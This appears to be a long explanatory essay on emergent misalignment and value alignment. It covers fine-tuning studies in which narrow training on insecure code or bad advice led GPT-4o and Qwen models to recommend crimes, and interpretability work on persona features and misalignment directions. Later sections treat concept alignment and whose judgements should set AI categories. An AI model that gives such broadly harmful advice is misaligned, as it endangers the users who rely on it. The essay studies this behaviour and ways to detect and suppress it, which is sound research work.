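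One character can't explain all of the misalignment. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while strengthening a feature related to sarcasm did increase errors. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also found that bad-advice training weakens features associated with the model's usual helpful manner. Restoring the most affected one brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Suppressing many of these protective features in the original model, however, caused little misalignment. Bad training may therefore both add something harmful and remove something that normally holds it back.

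Other researchers looked for a single direction instead of a set of features. *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* reports that removing a direction taken from one misaligned version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model could reduce misalignment in versions trained on other data. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing the direction from the internal states at every layer cut one model's misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. Removing it only from what the LoRA addition contributed to those states cut misalignment to 13%, so most of the harmful effect must have reached that direction indirectly. A minimal LoRA addition also caused misalignment through a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to the main one.

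These models all started from the same checkpoint, which could be why their directions agreed. The same caution applies to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which compared three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B. It identified three attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, that contributed to misalignment in all three. Swapping the heads' activity between versions worked only partly, so the versions used some of the same parts of the model but not in exactly the same way.

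### Why the narrow lesson spreads

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that a model can learn to write insecure code and otherwise stay the same if training penalizes changes to its other answers. Without the penalty, the model becomes generally misaligned, a solution that fits the training data better and is more stable. Experts surveyed before the results were known failed to predict that the misalignment would become general. The closeness between writing insecure code and general misalignment therefore depends on what is easiest for the model to learn, and people's own sense of similarity was a poor guide to it.

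Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, explain the spread with the same kind of arithmetic as the "owl" and "087" example. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours in proportion to their similarity. Moving the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" had the same kind of side effect, because it also moved "winter" towards "kind". In this account, bottlenecks inside the model could link behaviours much as the output bottleneck links tokens, though the overlap between any two features would still depend on training.

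If closeness determines how misalignment spreads, the spread should be predictable before any harmful training. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this with 822 prompts in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In the original model, they measured the cosine between the internal state for each prompt and the average state for the harmful training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, meaning that prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

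That is direct evidence that a learned distance predicts how behaviour generalises. But Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the best-performing layer, so the distance predicts the answer to any single prompt less well than −0.73 would imply. The automatic ratings also correlated with human ratings at only 0.60. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) separately reached a similar conclusion in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They found that a model's internal states before the harmful training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

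### The same content in another form

Li and colleagues also found that closeness in these experiments depends on the form of the training data as well as its content. They rewrote bad medical advice and a set of answers expressing unpopular tastes as computer code. For example, the question "What kind of music do you like?", answered in favour of out-of-tune recorder solos, became a request for a function that returns the model's favourite music. The same content caused much less misalignment as code, and changing the format reduced the rate by 52.5% on average.

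They then compared the misalignment directions of models trained on different data. The table shows the average cosine between two directions, each from a separately trained version of the same model.

| Model | First training set | Second training set | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo | bad medical advice | risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | bad medical advice | insecure code | −0.04 |
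| Qwen | bad medical advice | unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice | the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice | unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Few people would call dangerous medical advice more similar to a fondness for bad recorder music than to the same advice in another format. The medical advice and odd tastes sets both consist of conversational answers that a helpful assistant wouldn't normally give, and that may be what their directions have in common. The cosines don't establish that the model represents odd tastes as evil.

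Removing a direction that comes from the wrong data can even make a model more misaligned. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that no single misalignment direction works for all training data. This needn't conflict with the toxic persona feature, which Wang and colleagues found after training on both code and advice. A misalignment direction averages over everything that differs between aligned and misaligned answers, so two models can share one feature and still have very different directions. Wang and colleagues also found that the insecure-code model had the most unusual mix of active features.

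Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment isn't a general switch to an evil character. When they just instructed four models to be evil, the harmfulness of the responses had no consistent relation to a prompt's distance from the insecure code. After they trained the models on that code, the relation was strong in all four. These results count against a uniform change of character, but they would also fit a character that some prompts bring out more than others.

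Distance from the training data also fails to predict the effect of some very small changes. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of eight questions, in 200 different ways for each. In the four misaligned models they examined, the average harmfulness score for the same question varied by 51 to 74 points between versions. In the three models they analysed further, distance hardly predicted these changes, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12. A direction fitted to the model's harmfulness scores on other prompts did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. A misaligned model can therefore give very different answers to two versions of a question that any reader would treat as the same.

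## Whether human values can be taught without human concepts

An AI system that has learned to avoid cruelty in its training examples will later encounter cases that nobody labelled. How it acts will depend on which of those cases it groups with the examples. Emergent misalignment showed that a model can link behaviours few people would have grouped together, so developers can't assume that a system will apply a moral word to new cases as they would.

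### The value-loading problem

The value-loading problem is the problem of how to get intended values into an AI system. *A Roadmap for the Value-Loading Problem* (Hoang, 2018) describes it as robustly encoding moral values into an AI agent that interacts with a complex environment. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the term.

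In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, and defining it through other human concepts, such as enjoyment, only adds more terms to define. The definition would eventually have to consist of mathematical operators and addresses in the computer's memory.

Bostrom considered several ways to give a system values besides writing them out in code. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading group's notes on his book, lists rewarding good behaviour, selecting good systems over many generations, and imitating the way people acquire values as they grow up. Developers could also give a system temporary values and replace them once its concepts are sophisticated enough to express the intended ones. These approaches don't require a written definition of the values, but they rely on the system forming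 categories like ours.

In Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, an essay from 2008, this is where the difficulty lies.

Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise happiness in faces and voices, and then making human happiness their goal. In response, Yudkowsky warned that a very powerful system might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard replied that such a capable system could easily tell these from real people, but a system that can tell them apart could still count both as smiles.

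Labelled examples can't settle it either. If someone labels three pictures out of ten as smiles or not, there are still 2^7 = 128 ways to label the other seven, and a learner has to choose among them by its own measure of similarity. Watanabe's theorem rests on the same counting. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier that labelled wolves in snow correctly but had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background.

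### Learning the wrong value from the right behaviour

Concept alignment is agreement between a person and an AI system on the categories they use to describe a situation. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that value alignment requires it, because what people value depends on the concepts they use. For example, if someone stands in a bike lane without realising it is one, an observer who assumes they know might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

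Their model builds on inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and looks for behaviour that earns them, while the inverse method starts with behaviour and infers the rewards, which stand in for the person's values. The observer sees a path ζ, which lists each position and the step the person took from it, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) × P(R) / P(ζ)

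Here R is one possible set of rewards, P(R) is its probability before the observer sees anything, and P(ζ | R) is the probability that someone with those rewards would take that path. To calculate P(ζ | R), the observer multiplies the probabilities of the individual steps, assuming the person plans well and knows how the surroundings work.

Rane and colleagues drop the assumption about the person's knowledge. People often plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings, called a construal. If C stands for the construal, the observer now infers both at once:

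P(R, C | ζ) = P(ζ | R, C) × P(R, C) / P(ζ)

In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't know the building is unlocked, she will go to the restaurant.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an observer watches Alice on three mornings. On the first, the bakery is open to the street, and she goes there. On the other two, the only way into the bakery is through the building, and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places, and always goes to the restaurant when she thinks she can't reach the bakery.

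| Alice prefers | Knows about the building? | Probability of these three trips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bakery | yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| restaurant | yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| bakery | no | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| restaurant | no | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

Two observers see Alice make the same trips, and she acts sensibly on all of them. The observer who takes her knowledge for granted compares only the first two rows and concludes with 90% confidence that she prefers the restaurant. The other starts with all four rows equally likely and concludes with 83% confidence (0.909/1.09) that she prefers the bakery.

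Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much reward an observer could lose by ignoring construals:

gap ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

R_max is the largest possible reward, γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and the mismatch measures how far the construal departs from the real surroundings. This limit can exceed the largest possible gap. If γ is 0.9 and each reward lies between −1 and 1, total reward ranges from −10 to 10, so the gap can't exceed 20. Yet a door that opens in reality but not in the construal has a mismatch of 2, for which the formula gives a limit of 180. The formula therefore allows for a serious error, but whether one occurs has to be tested in the simulations.

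### The maze experiment

The simulations replaced the city with three small mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blue blocks stood in the way, but a person could walk through their lighter blue squares, called "notches", if they noticed them. In the hardest scenario, the simulated person preferred pink but ignored the notches, so they reached the pink goal in only one of the three mazes. The standard method wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that this person preferred yellow. The method that also inferred the person's construal correctly identified pink. When the person understood the notches, the two methods did about equally well.

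Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred.

| Walker's preference | Walker understood the notches? | Participants who got the preference right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pink | yes | 99% |
| pink | no | 70% |
| yellow | yes | 98% |
| yellow | no | 98% |

The participants' answers had a correlation of 0.970 with the new method's and 0.757 with the standard method's. Each correlation is based on only four scenarios, and the difference comes largely from the hard one. The instructions also told participants that walkers might overlook the notches and would always choose their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that most people can take someone's concepts into account after a strong hint, but not that they do so unprompted. Even with the hint, 30% of participants made the same mistake as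 the standard method.

Rane and colleagues acknowledge that they knew in advance which feature a walker might overlook, whereas real situations have countless features. The mazes also differ from moral concepts in that a walker who ignores the notches is missing a fact about which squares are passable, while two people who disagree about what is cruel may both know all the facts.

### One instruction, two kinds of conduct

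Young children often think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even when the amounts are equal. Rane and colleagues point out that a child and an adult might then find it hard to agree on a fair division. Both could want equal shares and still disagree about whether they had them. Measuring the juice would show that the adult is right.

There is no object like a jug to point to for "cruel". Suppose two groups agree that cruelty is wrong and that beating a dog for fun is a central example. They judge other acts by their resemblance to it in the suffering caused and the intent to hurt, each scored from 0 to 1. Group A gives suffering a weight of 0.8 and intent 0.2, and group B reverses the weights. An act's similarity to the central example is 1 minus the sum of the weighted differences, and each group calls an act cruel if its similarity is at least 0.6. All the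 numbers are invented.

| Act | Suffering | Intent | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beating a dog for fun | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keeping hens in tiny cages | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Sending a spiteful note that barely upsets anyone | 0.1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Giving a dog a bath | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Suppose each group trains an AI system, and both systems are told not to help with anything cruel. The first refuses to design the cages but writes the note, and the second does the opposite. If the training examples included only the beating and the bath, the two groups would have labelled them identically, and no one could tell from the data which system the developers were building.

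Averaging the two standards doesn't solve the problem. With equal weights, the cages score 0.50 and the note 0.55, so a system that used the average would help with both, although each group objects to one of them.

### Words that describe and judge at once

Philosophers call "cruel" a thick concept because it both describes an act and evaluates it. "Bad" and "wrong" are thin because they evaluate an act but describe little about it. The term "thick concept" comes from Bernard Williams, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. "Selfish" is also thick, since calling an act selfish describes it as putting the agent's interests ahead of other people's and normally criticises it too.

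If the description in a thick concept can be separated from the evaluation, developers could teach a system the description and add the evaluation afterwards. "Selfish" might then mean something like "bad because it gives too much priority to oneself". But not all philosophers who defend separability think the description alone picks out the right acts. Stephan Burton, for example, proposed that a selfish act is bad because of some particular instance of putting oneself first, so the details of the case can matter.

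John McDowell argued that the descriptive part of an evaluative word's meaning can't always be separated from the evaluation. He thought that an outsider who couldn't even imagine sharing the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" couldn't learn to apply it correctly to new cases, because doing so requires understanding its evaluative point. Some philosophers go further and claim that the acts covered by an evaluative word need not share any non-evaluative similarity, which they call shapelessness. If this is true of "cruel", a system that groups acts only by physical or behavioural similarity will misclassify some of them, however many examples it is trained on.

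Experiments haven't settled the dispute. Willemsen and Reuter, in *Separability and the Effect of Valence*, tested whether a speaker can use a thick word and then cancel the evaluation, as in "that was cruel, but I don't mean it was bad". They found that people can cancel the evaluation for positive words but not for negative ones. Their best explanation is that different social norms govern praise and criticism, which leaves open whether the meanings have separable parts.

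A language model differs somewhat from McDowell's outsider because its training text contains people's evaluations as well as descriptions of what happened. Good versus bad was even the main dimension of the scales that Kozlowski and colleagues built from Gemma's word vectors. A model could therefore learn to predict what a community calls lewd or cruel even if shapelessness is true. But web text comes from many communities, so a model also has to infer whose use of the word applies.

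### Do the right categories come for free?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose reply to Bostrom appears in *Superintelligence 20*, expected that understanding human ethics would be one of the easier problems for AI, because a system that could manipulate people would already need to know what they consider moral. He suggested telling the system to do nothing that most of a chosen set of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. He also found it hard to see why developers couldn't get a system to follow a morality it understood.

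Today's language models support the first half of this argument better than the second. They can discuss morality fluently, but understanding what people disapprove of doesn't ensure that a system avoids it. Training GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of bad advice was enough to make it recommend crimes.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, offers a more general reason for optimism. Most details of a thing don't affect what happens far away from it. For example, predicting a gas's pressure on its container requires its temperature and density but not the position of every molecule. The hypothesis is that many different learners will arrive at roughly the same useful summaries, and that ordinary human concepts are largely such summaries. If so, an AI system would have a concept of a tree because the concept is a useful summary of part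 of the world, whether or not anyone taught it the word.

The clearest evidence concerns simple visual features. Image networks and animal visual systems both develop detectors for edges at particular angles, and researchers have found individual units in different vision models that respond to the same patterns. These findings fit the hypothesis, but an edge is much simpler than a concept like "tree", let alone "cruel".

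Even if some categories are more natural than others, people may still have to choose between them. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) accepts that some concepts divide up the world better than others, but argues that the best measure of similarity is subjective until people agree on a goal. A discussion in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* considers what happens when the world changes. If people create new kinds of tree, for example, they have to debate whether these count as trees, even though the old concept fitted the old trees perfectly well.

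### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and capable models supposedly recover the reality that produced them.

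Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions. They also show that, in an idealised world, certain contrastive learners learn vectors whose dot products equal pointwise mutual information plus a constant, much as word2vec does. If every picture and every sentence corresponded to exactly one event, the co-occurrence counts would be the same for both, and so would the similarities. Colours roughly fit this prediction, with similar arrangements obtained from co-occurrence in images, from language models and from human perception.

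Their main test compared language models with vision models on Wikipedia pictures and captions. The score was the average share of an item's nearest neighbours among the captions that were also its nearest neighbours among the pictures. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Later work using the same protocol took ten neighbours from 1,024 items. If the original test did the same, only 1.6 of the ten matched on average, though chance would give about 0.1.

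### What later measurements changed

Part of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher even when there is no real similarity between them. Wide layers make unrelated vectors look similar under some measures, and deep models give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match.

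To correct for this, they shuffled which caption went with which picture, recalculated the score many times, and took the level that only about 5% of the scores exceeded as the new zero:

calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.16, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. Both have a calibrated score of 0.17, so the large model's apparent advantage disappears.

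Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, this correction removed most of the trend in measures that compare all the similarities at once. The correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure but stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances, and they call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

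You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, they linked all the items into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also grew with model size. They then gave less credit to shared neighbours and links whose lengths differed between the models. The second column below shows how much credit they gave when lengths differed by 10%, and the other two show how much of the original score was left.

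| Strictness | Credit for a 10% difference | Left for neighbours | Left for links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| loose | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| medium | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| strict | under 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule is bound to lower the scores, but the advantage of larger models also shrank as the rule became stricter, which is more informative. Models seem to be converging much more on which things belong together than on how far apart those things are. Both studies used language models from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones might behave differently.

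According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers also have no consensus on what the models are converging on. The paper argues that the models alone are unlikely to explain the convergence, because a representation depends on the input data as well. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that two models can have similar internal structures without representing the same reality. A claim about reality therefore needs a separate account of what makes a vector stand for one thing rather than another.

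### From physical kinds to moral ones

None of these measurements tested moral categories, and there are reasons to doubt that the results would apply to them. The argument for convergence is strongest when different kinds of data record the same events. A photograph and a sentence can both record that a car is red. But a photograph of someone holding down a struggling dog may not show whether the person is hurting it or treating a wound. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they found that language and vision models agreed more when captions were more detailed.

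For words like "cruel", models depend heavily on text, and they share much of that text with each other. If they all put the same acts near "cruel", they may only have learned the most common usage on the web. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, not to remove them. Agreement among models would be better evidence of a natural moral category if they had learned from text written by communities with little contact with each other.

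The lack of agreement on distances also matters, because many moral disputes are about where a category ends. Suppose two models rank three acts in the same order by similarity to a central case of cruelty, but one gives them scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and the other 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.6, two of the acts count as cruel under the first model and only one under the second. Groups A and B differ more, since they also disagree on the order.

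Greater capability might also make learners converge on how people use a word without giving them a reason to prefer one group's usage. A very good learner would discover that group A and group B use "cruel" differently, and would predict each group's verdicts accurately. Moral realists, who believe that moral questions have correct answers independent of anyone's opinion, may hope that capable systems would also find the right category. But success at predicting what people write wouldn't show that a system had found it.

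In some cases, a word has no established usage for a system to learn. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long legal dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a system whether ending her life support was murder, because nobody then had to consider the question. People had to argue about it, and their arguments helped determine the answers they reached.

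People also adjust their concepts to each other's in conversation, and Rane and colleagues suggest that AI systems should learn to do the same. A system could ask whether "cruel" covers the hens instead of guessing from the dog. The answer would show what the person giving the instruction meant, though someone else affected by the system's actions might answer differently.

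## Who should decide which pairs count as similar

An AI system that asks its user whether "cruel" covers keeping hens in tiny cages gets one person's answer. A comment filter or a chatbot serves millions of people, and someone has to settle many such questions before anyone uses it. The candidates are the people who wrote the training text, paid annotators, the people a decision affects, developers, users and governments. Each already settles some of these questions, so the dispute is mostly about who should prevail when they disagree.

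### The authors of the training text

For most words, usage is the only available basis for deciding which pairs are similar. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens contains about five billion pairs, far too many for any panel to score, but a model can learn distances for all of them from web text. Dictionary makers also work from what people write, and few would want a committee to decide how close "car" is to "bus".

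However, the writers never agreed to this role. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of participation involuntary. It is also very unequal, because people who post more have more influence, and developers' filters remove some varieties of a language more than others. Usage also includes abuse, which led an ordinary classifier to rate "Some people are gay" as almost certainly toxic.

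People who want usage to decide similarity can rely on later training to correct the bad cases and leave the rest alone, but only for pairs that somebody thinks to check. Nobody had listed insecure code and advice to rob a bank, for example, as a pair that needed separating.

### Paid annotators

Developers can tell annotators in what respect to compare two texts, ask for their reasons and count how many disagree. Critics usually object that annotators are few, unrepresentative and bound by guidelines that a company wrote. Recruiting more widely and recording who gave each judgement can answer this objection, and two large datasets were built this way. Participants in both chose between answers to a prompt instead of scoring similarity, and a model can learn from their choices which differences between answers matter.

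For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on subjects they chose. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave them no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

The ranking of the models depended on who rated them and on the topic of conversation. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. One model did well on controversial topics but poorly when people could talk about anything. These shifts are noisy, because samples of 100 people often produced different rankings by chance.

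Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose a model for everyone. They drew people at random, picked the model those people rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited everyone else. Larger groups usually made better choices for the whole population. When 100 American men chose, the American sample as a whole tended to do worse than when 100 representative people chose. When 100 white Americans chose, the average for the whole sample was, if anything, better, but participants who were not white did worse, which a developer who checked only the average would have missed.

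No choice of raters produced a model that suited most people. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of giving the answer a person liked best among those shown. PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated, so preferences may vary more in the wider world.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that it also matters who writes the answers that raters choose from. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, with four answers to each. For most prompts, two answers leaned towards opposite ends of a scale of values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default. The two main scales run from traditional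 to secular values and from security to self-expression.

People in every country varied widely on both scales. The 21 models tested fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner when they answered in English. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both scales. The models leaned this way less in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some moved the other way in Hindi.

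Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown, so recruiting people who prefer traditional answers achieves little if they never see one. When a model produced four answers in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that stressed security. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as an artificial rater that always picked whichever answer better fitted a given value. Fine-tuning on its choices barely changed the models. When the prompt instead asked for "four responses that represent diverse values", the two shares rose to 60% and 53%, and the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

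They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. The table compares it with PRISM and with HH, an early dataset of judgements about helpful and harmless answers.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
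| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters most for deciding between raters. With one judgement per prompt, nobody can tell a divisive question from a careless answer.

### Nine judges who split five to four

Once several people have judged the same pair, someone has to turn their answers into a rule. Suppose a forum gets the comments "Typical tourists, always late" and "Typical Germans, always late". Nine people say whether a filter that deletes one must delete the other. Five say yes and four say no. Three of the nine are German, and only one of them says yes.

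| Rule | Treat the comments alike? | If one non-German judge switches to no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | yes | no |
| Yes if anyone asks for it | yes | yes |
| Jury of the three Germans | no | no |
| Keep the whole distribution | 56% say yes | 44% say yes |

Majority vote is easy to explain and gives every judge the same weight, but when five of nine judges say yes, one changed vote would reverse the result. If the nine are a random sample, that split is compatible with about 27% to 81% of the population saying yes.

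The second rule, which Dorner and colleagues mention, makes sense if wrongly treating two comments as different does much more harm than wrongly treating them as similar. But its result depends too much on the number of judges. If 10% of the population would call a pair similar, there is a 61% chance that at least one of nine judges will, and a 99.5% chance that at least one of fifty will. With enough judges, a filter would have to treat even "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" alike.

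A jury can give the decision to people who know how a remark sounds to its target. In the example, the jury reverses the result, so whoever picks the jurors has much of the power. Chance also has a lot of influence, since a jury of three drawn at random from these nine would contradict the majority of the nine about 40% of the time.

Storing the full distribution of judges' answers preserves the most information. A developer could give a split pair less weight in training, for example by multiplying the penalty for treating the two comments differently by 0.56. But the filter must still delete a comment or leave it up, so someone has to set a threshold or send divided cases to a moderator. Storing the distribution keeps this choice visible and lets a forum change it later without asking the judges again, while storing only the majority label fixes it for every later use of the data.

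### The people affected

Members of a group may notice what others miss, for example that changing "You boys" to "You Hindus" can turn a friendly remark into a mocking one. A wrong decision also harms them. But members seldom all agree, and someone has to decide who belongs to the group.

Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, encountered both problems when using records of real defendants from COMPAS, a system that scores how likely a person is to commit another crime. Ten annotators judged 500 pairs of African-American defendants, and ten judged 500 pairs of white defendants. The cards showed age, sex, charge and criminal history but not race, although the heading named the population. The question was "Should a risk assessment system treat these two defendants similarly?" Agreement was 0.55 and 0.51 respectively, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shah took the majority answer for each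 pair, counted ties as "not similar", and fitted a distance measure to the results.

In a second study, thirty Black and thirty white respondents each saw 200 pairs of defendants that this measure counted as similar, with a risk score for each defendant. They said whether the gap between the two scores was acceptable. Black respondents accepted 42% of the gaps and white respondents 50%. By one estimate, the largest gap a typical respondent would tolerate was 0.035 for Black respondents and 0.060 for white respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

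This is weak evidence that the two communities have different standards. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.035 to 0.075, which includes zero. Agreement within each panel was only about 0.4. Each panel also judged defendants of its own race, so any difference could come from the cases or from the panelists. Shah recruited respondents by race, not by experience of the courts, although the people most affected by a risk score are defendants and the victims of later crimes.

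Letting each group judge its own cases has a more basic limit. Shah points out that a system could score everyone in one community 0 and everyone in another 1 without breaking either community's rules, because those rules cover only comparisons within each community. Someone has to make the comparisons between groups, and neither group can do that alone.

### Meeting two standards at once

One way to avoid choosing between groups is to satisfy all of them. Shah calculates the largest change this would make to anyone's score.

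Four people have risk scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Community A considers the first two alike and the last two alike, and wants the scores within each pair to differ by at most 1/6. Community B wants the same for the middle two.

| Standard met | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Largest change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1/12 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 11/12 | 1/12 |
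| B | 0 | 5/12 | 7/12 | 1 | 1/12 |
| A and B | 1/4 | 5/12 | 7/12 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Either standard alone costs 1/12, but both together cost 1/4, three times as much. This is because the comparisons form a chain. If each neighbouring pair can differ by at most 1/6, persons 1 and 4 can differ by at most 1/2, although neither community ever compared them. In general,

smallest possible cost = ½ × the largest value of (gap between two scores − gap the chain allows)

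For persons 1 and 4, this is ½ × (1 − ½) = ¼. In Shah's paper, either standard A or standard B might turn out to apply, but the arithmetic is the same when both apply at once.

Meeting A leads to a larger loss when an earlier rule must also be kept. Meeting A alone widens the gap between persons 2 and 3 from 1/3 to 1/2. If an existing rule limits the gap between neighbours to 1/3, meeting A while keeping that rule leads to a loss of 1/6, twice the loss without the rule.

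With n people, the loss from meeting every standard can be up to n − 1 times the largest loss from meeting any one of them alone. Shah shows that the factor is smaller than this worst case when the permitted gaps are not too tiny. The loss also never exceeds 1/2, because giving everyone a score of 0.5 satisfies every rule of this kind.

Satisfying everyone is a poor goal by itself, because a model can do it by giving everyone nearly the same score. Shah took a trained risk model in which 22% of the similar pairs broke the tolerances from the second study, and moved every score 90% of the way to 0.5. No violations remained in the sample. Accuracy stayed at 68%, because no score crossed 0.5, and the defendants kept their order from lowest to highest risk. But every score now lay between 0.45 and 0.55, which made the scores worse estimates of probability. The average squared error rose from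 0.211 to 0.244, close to the 0.25 that a model would get by always predicting 0.5. A judge who took the scores at face value would think all the defendants were about equally likely to reoffend. Combining standards can be reasonable when they rarely form chains, and the parties can at least use the calculation to see what they would give up.

### Developers who publish behaviour rules

A developer has to settle conflicts that raters leave open, and a published rulebook lets outsiders see how it does so. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its rulebook, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. The model then has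 to decide which familiar situation the new one resembles.

The Spec also divides up authority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that instructions at the top level, called root, come only from the Spec. Users can override a user-level principle by saying so, and even hints from the context can override a guideline. OpenAI therefore decides a few comparisons itself and sets defaults for the rest.

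Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls it a detailed description of the company's vision for Claude's values and behaviour, with the reasons behind it. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. A description of good character leaves more of the grouping to the model than a rule, which can name the cases it covers. This may help in cases nobody foresaw, but it makes it harder to check in advance which cases the model will treat as alike.

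The main objection to letting developers decide is that they have their own interests and nobody elected them. The aims of the October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) included protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm". A company with that aim has a reason to count a harmless request as similar to a dangerous one if the answer might look bad in a newspaper.

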